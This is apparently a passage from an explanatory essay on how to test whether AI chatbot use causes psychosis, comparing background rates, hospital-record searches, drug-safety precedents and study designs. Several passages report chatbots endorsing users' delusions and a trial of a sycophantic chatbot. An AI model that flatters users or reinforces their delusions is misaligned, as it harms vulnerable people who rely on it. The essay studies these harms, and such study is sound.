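A chatbot company that searches its own logs chooses the definition of harm, the detector's threshold and whether to publish the result. It also bears any losses from acting on bad news. In March 2025, after a study of heavy users produced troubling findings, OpenAI's safety researchers had the idea of prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to the MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed until reports of severe effects emerged months later. Their criticism may have been fair, but a company that doubts a small study can run a larger one using data that outsiders don't have.

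OpenAI published its prevalence estimates in the same post as its claim that a model update had reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The company had both set the standard for a satisfactory reply and measured its own compliance. Companies sometimes publish unflattering results, as Anthropic did when its researchers reported that users seemed to like the conversations that put them at risk. But a company that searches carefully may appear more dangerous than a rival that doesn't search, as with California's referral counts.

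Drug companies monitor their own products too, but they must send individual reports to regulators, who can analyse them independently. Outsiders still get access to chatbot logs mostly through lawsuits and investigations. Several American states subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of user safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026). A subpoena may produce past records, but surveillance needs the same data every month.

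An outside auditor could test a company's detector without seeing any private conversations. The auditor would submit a mix of donated conversations from people with confirmed delusions and from healthy people, and the company would return the detector's results without knowing which group each conversation came from. The healthy group would have to be very large. By the rule of three, a detector that raised no false alarms among 3,000 healthy users could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 0.1%, above the 0.07% that OpenAI was trying to measure. With no false alarms among 100,000 healthy users, the upper limit would fall to 0.003%.

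## Testing a signal against background rates and comparison groups

Even if OpenAI could perfectly detect which ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, it would not know how many of them would have been well without ChatGPT. To estimate that, epidemiologists compare the number of cases among users with the number they would expect from the background rate, or compare users with similar people who had a different exposure.

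### How many cases coincidence produces

The expected number of cases is simple to calculate:

expected cases = people × years × background rate

*International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17* (Jongsma, Turner and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known background rate for psychosis. It pooled studies of first episodes in people aged 18 to 64 and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year (95% limits 22.0 to 31.7). ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. At this rate, about 239,000 of them (198,000 to 285,000 using the 95% limits) would develop a first psychosis every year, or 4,600 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect.

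The real uncertainty is larger, because 140 of the review's 177 studies took place in Europe and only two in Africa, and because the rates depend on how cases were counted. Studies that used population registers found rates of non-affective psychosis (psychosis that is not part of a mood disorder) almost ten times as high as those from studies that counted people arriving at a clinic. The calculation also leaves out relapses. If 0.4% of users already had a psychotic illness and a quarter of them relapsed each year, that would add 900,000 episodes.

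Given these numbers, a few hundred reports are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis. The support-group study described 102 people with delusions. Even if chatbots had harmed nobody, the group would have received that many accounts if one in every 2,300 of the 239,000 newly psychotic users, or someone close to them, had written to it. All 102 people would still have fallen ill while using a chatbot, because all 239,000 did.

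The same numbers make a real harm hard to detect. If ChatGPT caused delusions in one user in 100,000 each year, as in the example at the beginning, there would be 9,000 extra cases, an increase of less than 4%. The background rate is uncertain by almost 20% in either direction.

Analysts can reduce the expected number of coincidental cases by counting only those that begin soon after a specific exposure. Suppose 1% of users, or 9 million people, start a period of heavy use each month. About 200 of them would develop a first psychosis within 30 days by coincidence. If doctors confirmed 1,000 such cases in a month, coincidence would be a poor explanation, even if they had missed many others. The date someone first used a chatbot is much less useful, because an unrelated illness can easily begin during a long period of use. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* found a median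 length of use of 12 months among the 64 accounts that gave it.

### Unusual features and sudden changes

A feature of a case is evidence that a chatbot caused it if the feature is much more common in cases that chatbots caused than in other cases. Delusions about the chatbot are an obvious candidate. About half of the logs in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* contained discussions of AI sentience, and about half contained pseudoscientific theories on subjects such as faster-than-light travel. But people may also develop such delusions without using a chatbot. Bergson and colleagues found 28 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center whose delusions involved AI but whose notes recorded no chatbot use.

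Suppose chatbots cause 9,000 psychoses a year among users, in addition to 239,000 that would have occurred anyway. The chance that a chatbot caused a randomly chosen case is then 3.6%. If half of the caused cases involve a delusion about the chatbot, and a tenth of the others do, finding such a delusion raises the chance to 16%. A combination of features that was 50 times as common in caused cases would raise it to 65%. An example might be a first psychosis at age 50 that began days after a change in the chatbot and faded soon after the person stopped using it, with no family history, drug use or earlier loss of sleep. Nobody has measured how rare this is among people who don't use chatbots.

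A sudden change in the number of cases can also be informative, because background rates rarely jump overnight. Among 500 million users, about 1,460 would develop a first psychosis in any four days, and chance would usually move that number by no more than 75. A chatbot update that raised the risk by 10% for four days would therefore stand out if somebody recorded every case by its date of onset. But no health system does this, and people with psychosis often see a doctor only weeks or months after it begins.

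### The Danish records

Hospitals can do the equivalent of a log search by searching patients' notes for mentions of chatbots. Researchers led by the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched 10.7 million notes on 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each that ChatGPT suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients.

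Two assessors read the notes independently and then settled their disagreements. They judged 38 patients' notes compatible with harm from a chatbot. The main problem was delusions in 11 patients, suicidality or self-harm in six and an eating disorder in five. According to the notes, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their symptoms, and 20 used them for practical tasks.

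The assessors had instructions to count any case in which a chatbot "potentially contributes" to symptoms, including by being the object of a delusion or by answering questions about suicide methods. This rule is reasonable for finding cases to investigate, but it does not separate harm caused by the chatbot from coincidence, because a patient who asks a chatbot about suicide methods is usually suicidal already.

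The notes are also a poor record of who used chatbots. Only 0.23% of the patients had a note that mentioned one. If 20% of the patients used chatbots, staff had recorded about one user in 85. The researchers therefore could not compare users with non-users, and they warned that their results do not measure how often chatbots harm patients.

The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose over time. In *New research*, Aarhus University's statement about the study, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, but also calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg". Both may be true, since staff who did not ask about chatbots would have missed real cases. The study's records end in June 2025, when American newspapers had only just begun to cover the subject, so publicity probably explains fewer of its cases than of those in later collections.

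Morrin's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* outlines a similar search of anonymised records, including a review of notes about people with psychosis. The search will have the same gap unless staff asked most patients about chatbots.

### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 on 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt, in Tennessee. Their keywords included "ChatGPT" and "AI", according to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*. They kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder and discarded irrelevant matches, which left 73 people.

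Two raters sorted these patients into three groups and agreed on 86.1% of them.

| | Chatbot use that worsened psychosis | Neutral chatbot use, such as finding recipes | Delusions about AI, no recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 28 | 17 | 28 |
| Median age | 27.5 | 29 | 36.5 |
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 3 (18%) | 8 (29%) |
| Earlier psychiatric admission | 16 (57%) | 14 (82%) | 22 (79%) |

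Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots, but the way patients entered the neutral group could also explain the difference between the groups. A casual remark about recipes is more likely to appear in a long record than in a short one. If each note has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing such a remark, a long-term patient with 40 notes has a 3.9% chance of joining the neutral group, and a new patient with four notes has a 0.4% chance. The neutral group would then contain few first episodes even if chatbots had no effect.

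Patients in a first episode were also not necessarily healthy before it. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to worsen, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode had one, though some may have started the medication during that episode.

The paper also reports that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. That period covers 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put 16 cases in it. The excess may reflect GPT-4o, but chatbot use and doctors' awareness grew over the same months, and the notes named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. The earlier version of the paper called AI psychosis "an infrequent but real phenomenon". The published version says that the design cannot establish causation, which better describes what the notes can support.

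A hospital that asked all its new patients the same questions, as suggested earlier, could make a fairer comparison. If 5% of patients without psychosis had been heavy chatbot users, and the true odds ratio were 2, the hospital would need about 510 patients with psychosis and 510 without.

### Vanderbilt's rate and OpenAI's

Bergson and colleagues divide 28 by 215,712 to get a prevalence of 0.013%, which they say "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the two estimates measure different things. OpenAI's includes people whose psychosis has nothing to do with ChatGPT, while the 28 Vanderbilt cases include only patients whose doctors had recorded that a chatbot made their psychosis worse. OpenAI's estimate also covers a single week, while Vanderbilt's covers more than three years.

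The two figures are no longer similar when both are expressed per week. If each of the 28 episodes lasted ten weeks, an average of 1.6 patients would have been ill at any given time during the 176-week study. That is 0.0007% of the patients, about a hundredth of OpenAI's 0.07%. Many patients will have been in care for only part of the study, and correcting for this would raise the percentage, but probably not a hundredfold.

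Bergson and colleagues describe their 0.013% as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis, but they divided by everyone who had received mental health care. If 5% of those people had a psychotic disorder, the rate among them would be 0.26%, twenty times as high. The study did not count chatbot users, so neither rate measures how many of them became psychotic.

### How the weight-loss drug signal ended

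Reports in 2023 raised a signal linking semaglutide to suicidal thoughts and prompted an FDA review. The review, completed in January, found no increased risk with semaglutide or related drugs (FDA, 2026). The FDA asked the manufacturers of Wegovy, Saxenda and Zepbound to remove the warning about suicidal thoughts and behavior from their labels. The labels had carried that warning since the drugs were approved because of problems with older weight-loss medicines, not because of the 2023 reports.

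The FDA's early review of the drug trials had found no link, but each trial contained so few suicidal events that the estimate was very uncertain. The agency therefore combined 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients, of whom 60,338 had taken one of the drugs. It found no excess of suicidal thoughts or behavior, anxiety, depression, irritability or psychosis.

The FDA used Sentinel, its network of insurance records, to follow 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes who had just started either a GLP-1 receptor agonist or an SGLT2 inhibitor, a different kind of diabetes drug. Both groups had the same illness and had just begun a new treatment, which removes many of the differences between people who take a drug and people who don't. Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* gives the results, as well as a comparison with DPP-4 inhibitors,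 another class of diabetes drugs.

| | Intentional self-harm per 1,000 people a year | Hazard ratio for semaglutide and related drugs (95% limits) |
|---|---|---|
| Semaglutide and related drugs | 1.13 | – |
| SGLT2 inhibitors | 1.22 | 0.93 (0.81–1.08) |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 1.37 | 0.94 (0.82–1.07) |

A hazard ratio compares how quickly an event occurs in two groups, and 1 means no difference. The upper limit of 1.08 rules out an increase of more than about one extra case of self-harm per 10,000 people a year. In the spontaneous reports, by contrast, suicidal thoughts had been more than five times as prominent for semaglutide as for dapagliflozin, an SGLT2 inhibitor.

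The two results concern different outcomes, since insurance records capture self-harm that needed treatment but miss most suicidal thoughts. The people in the cohort had diabetes, while much of the worry concerned people taking the drugs only to lose weight, for whom the evidence comes mainly from the trials. In a review of the drugs' possible psychiatric effects, Schifano, De Luca and colleagues (2026) argue that totals from large trials can hide harm in a few vulnerable patients. They cite a study of 226 patients' charts that found new depressive episodes in 9.0%, but it had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many would have become depressed without the drugs.

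### Signals that later evidence upheld

Better evidence sometimes confirms a signal. After the Columbia experts reclassified the events in the antidepressant trials, the FDA still found that suicidal thoughts and behavior were nearly twice as frequent in children taking the drugs as in those taking a placebo. In October 2004 it ordered its strongest type of warning for children and adolescents, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

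American antidepressant labels give the difference from placebo in suicidal thoughts or behavior for each age group. For every 1,000 patients treated, there were 14 more cases among those under 18 and 5 more among those aged 18 to 24, but 1 fewer among those aged 25 to 64 and 6 fewer among those aged 65 or over. Analyzing adults of all ages together would have hidden the harm to the youngest adults.

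An observed-against-expected calculation could not easily have shown that antidepressants make some children suicidal, because depression itself can do the same. Randomized trials avoided this problem because the drug and placebo groups were similarly depressed at the start. The trials had too few participants to study deaths (none of the children died by suicide), so the warning on antidepressants is based on suicidal thoughts and behavior, which are less severe and more common.

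Rimonabant is a closer parallel to semaglutide because doctors prescribed it for weight loss. It blocked brain receptors that help control appetite, and it left the market because of concerns about depression and suicide, as Schifano and colleagues recount. Researchers therefore had good reason to take the semaglutide reports seriously in 2023, even though the suspicion turned out to be wrong.

### Four designs for chatbots

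Chatbot researchers have no equivalent of Sentinel, but they could use four kinds of comparison. The sample sizes in the table give an 80% chance of detecting the stated increase in first episodes of psychosis, from a background rate of 26.6 per 100,000 people a year.

| Design | Comparison | Protection against reverse causation | To detect a doubling | To detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
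| Cohort with measured use | Heavy users and similar people who use chatbots less | Researchers measure use before symptoms begin | 82,000 people per group for a year | 1.6 million per group for a year |
| Self-controlled case series | Each patient's months of heavy use and other months | Weak, unless something outside the illness determined when use rose | 90 patients | 1,600 patients |
| Natural experiment | People whose model changed and people who kept the old one, before and after | The company chose the date | 310,000 people per group | 6.2 million per group |
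| Randomised trial | People assigned to different versions | Chance decides who gets which version | 82,000 people per group for a year | 1.6 million per group for a year |

The figures for the case series assume that each patient used a chatbot heavily in 2 of 12 months. The figures for the natural experiment assume six months of records before the change and six months after.

### Cohorts with measured use

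A cohort study records how much people use chatbots, then follows them to see who becomes ill. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so at the end, and those who used them intensively at the end reported lower wellbeing and less time with other people.

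However, use at the start did not directly predict wellbeing a year later, after adjustment for earlier wellbeing and later use. The negative link was indirect, through later use, which was measured in the same survey as later wellbeing. People may therefore have turned to chatbots because they had become unhappy during the year. Almost two-thirds of the participants also dropped out, and those who remained reported their own use. The cohort of 439 was too small to study psychosis, since only about 0.12 new cases would be expected in a year.

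Differences between users could still bias a larger cohort. In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, people at raised risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI several times a day. Suppose 5% of people are at high risk and develop psychosis at a rate of 200 per 100,000 a year, compared with 17.5 per 100,000 for everyone else. If 10% of the low-risk group are heavy users, and the odds of heavy use are twice as high in the high-risk group, heavy users will have about 1.3 times the psychosis rate of other people even if chatbots are harmless. A cohort of 1.6 million people per group would detect this false excess very reliably.

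Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring psychosis risk at the start and comparing people with similar scores. They can also exclude chatbot use in the six months before a diagnosis, because early symptoms may already have increased it. A study modelled on Sentinel would follow people who had just become heavy chatbot users and compare them with people who had just become heavy players of an online game, since both groups may include people who are lonely or sleeping badly.

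### Self-controlled case series

In a self-controlled case series, researchers study only people who became ill and compare different periods in each person's life. Genes, childhood and family history are the same in every period, so they cannot explain a difference. If each person used a chatbot heavily for 2 months out of 12, and heavy use had no effect, about 15 of 90 illnesses would begin in the heavy-use months. If heavy use doubled the risk, about 26 would.

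*Prescription psychostimulants, atomoxetine and the risk of psychosis in adults* makes a similar comparison, between the year before and the year after treatment began, in 3,770 Swedish patients with a history of psychosis. Only the 753 who had a psychotic event in one of those years could contribute to the comparison. With chatbots, too, relapses would be easier to study than first episodes, because people with a history of psychosis are more likely to have an episode and their doctors already keep records.

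The method assumes the illness does not change the exposure, which is often false for chatbots. Suppose heavy use is harmless, but 20 of the 90 people started it because of early symptoms and were diagnosed during the two months of heavy use. The count in those months would rise to about 32, and heavy use would appear to multiply the risk by 2.7. Researchers can date the illness from its first symptom instead of its diagnosis and look separately at the month before heavy use began. A peak in onsets that month would suggest the illness came first. Studying suicide requires a modified method because the person has no later months to compare.

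*The Dynamics of Delusion* used the volunteers' logs described earlier to examine how users and chatbots influenced each other. Chatbots endorsed delusions in 28.6% of their messages, nearly twice the rate for users. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot, which is evidence against the idea that the chatbots merely repeated what users already believed. But a conversation that stays on one topic for an hour could produce part of this pattern, and the logs cannot show whether the users would have become ill without a chatbot.

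### Model releases and withdrawals

When a company changes a chatbot for everyone on one date, the timing doesn't depend on any user's illness. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o is the most promising case. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the company made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests, and ended developers' access to it in February 2026. Free users therefore lost GPT-4o before many paying users did.

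If GPT-4o contributed to psychosis, new cases in autumn 2025 should have fallen more among free users, who had lost access to it, than among paying users, who could keep it. Suppose the rate fell from 32 to 27 per 100,000 among free users, and from 36 to 35 among paying users. The withdrawal would then account for about 4 of the 5 fewer cases per 100,000 among free users, because the rate among paying users also fell by 1. Researchers should include all paying users, even those who switched to GPT-5, because people who chose to keep GPT-4o may have been the most attached to it. OpenAI would have to supply the account types and dates, and health services would have to supply the diagnoses.

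No published study has done this with diagnoses, but Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did it with language on Reddit in *Disrupted Companionship*. They compiled 30 changes to AI companions, including the withdrawal of GPT-4o, and had enough data to analyse 19. They used software to classify 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. To help account for wider trends, they also used posts from three unrelated forums, about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

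After an average change, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5%. The 95% interval for the increase in suicidal expression narrowly included zero. The increase was larger when a company had removed something users relied on for the relationship, such as a particular model or romantic role-play.

These results concern the harm of taking a companion away, so they cannot show whether using it had been harmful. They complicate the test with GPT-4o, because a withdrawal could cause short-term distress while removing a longer-term risk. Researchers should therefore look at several months after the change, not only the first two weeks. The Reddit results may also overstate the distress, because upset users may have posted more than others, and because Do and colleagues generally included a change only if users had publicly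 objected to it or it ended access to the companion altogether.

Before-and-after comparisons offer less protection against confounding when users choose the start date themselves. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compared Reddit users before and after they took up AI companions with three control groups. Signs of suicidal thoughts in their language increased by 28% to 52% relative to the controls, and signs of loneliness by 63% to 106%. But the end of a marriage, for example, could lead someone to start using a companion and to start writing about loneliness in the same month, even if the companion had no effect.

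Researchers without account data could look for a jump in hospital admissions across a region. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on hospital admissions for psychiatric disorders* followed 5.2 million Italians and found that first psychiatric admissions fell by about 13% after the pandemic began. A change to one chatbot would usually have a much smaller effect. If 5% of people used it heavily and an update doubled their risk, admissions for new psychosis would rise by only 5%. Admissions are also an imperfect measure of illness, since some people in Italy may have been just as ill during the pandemic but stayed away from hospital.

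### Randomised trials

Random assignment deals with reverse causation best, because neither participants nor their symptoms determine which chatbot they get. Researchers can't ethically assign people to a chatbot to see whether they become psychotic, so they have measured milder outcomes.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of an open language model that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. They varied this by adjusting the model's internal calculations, which gave them something close to a dose. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

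People who used relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot reported more distress at parting from it than people who used colder versions, by 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also became more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, by about 5 points. Attachment was highest with moderately relationship-seeking versions, because the most effusive version put people off. The researchers classified participants as showing signs of dependence, a statistical category rather than a diagnosis, if they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. They estimated one additional such person for every 23 exposed to a relationship-seeking version.

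The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on emotional health (estimated difference 0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). This rules out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. The trial provides almost no evidence about psychosis, since only 0.04 new cases would be expected among 2,028 people in that time.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Satisfaction with other people averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others. The sycophantic chatbot did not make participants rate themselves more highly against the average person, which is some evidence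 that flattery does not make most people grandiose. But the chatbots had no access to earlier conversations, and a few people could still react very differently from the average.

Randomised trials lose their advantage over cohort studies when researchers compare people by how much they chose to use the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned features of the chatbot and measured loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and problematic use. Lonelier participants may have chosen to talk for longer, so a link between hours of use and loneliness needs the same caution here as in a cohort study.

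About 390 people per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in an outcome such as loneliness. Sleep and how strongly a person holds a false belief would be more relevant to psychosis than general wellbeing is, but no one has shown that a small change in either predicts illness.

If a company expected to take several months to release a safeguard to everyone, it could ethically run a much larger trial by choosing at random which users got it first. If each group had 1.6 million consenting users with linked hospital records, and the second group got the safeguard a year after the first, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a one-sixth fall in new cases of psychosis. A year's delay would be hard to justify if the company already believed the safeguard would prevent serious harm, but a shorter delay would require more users.
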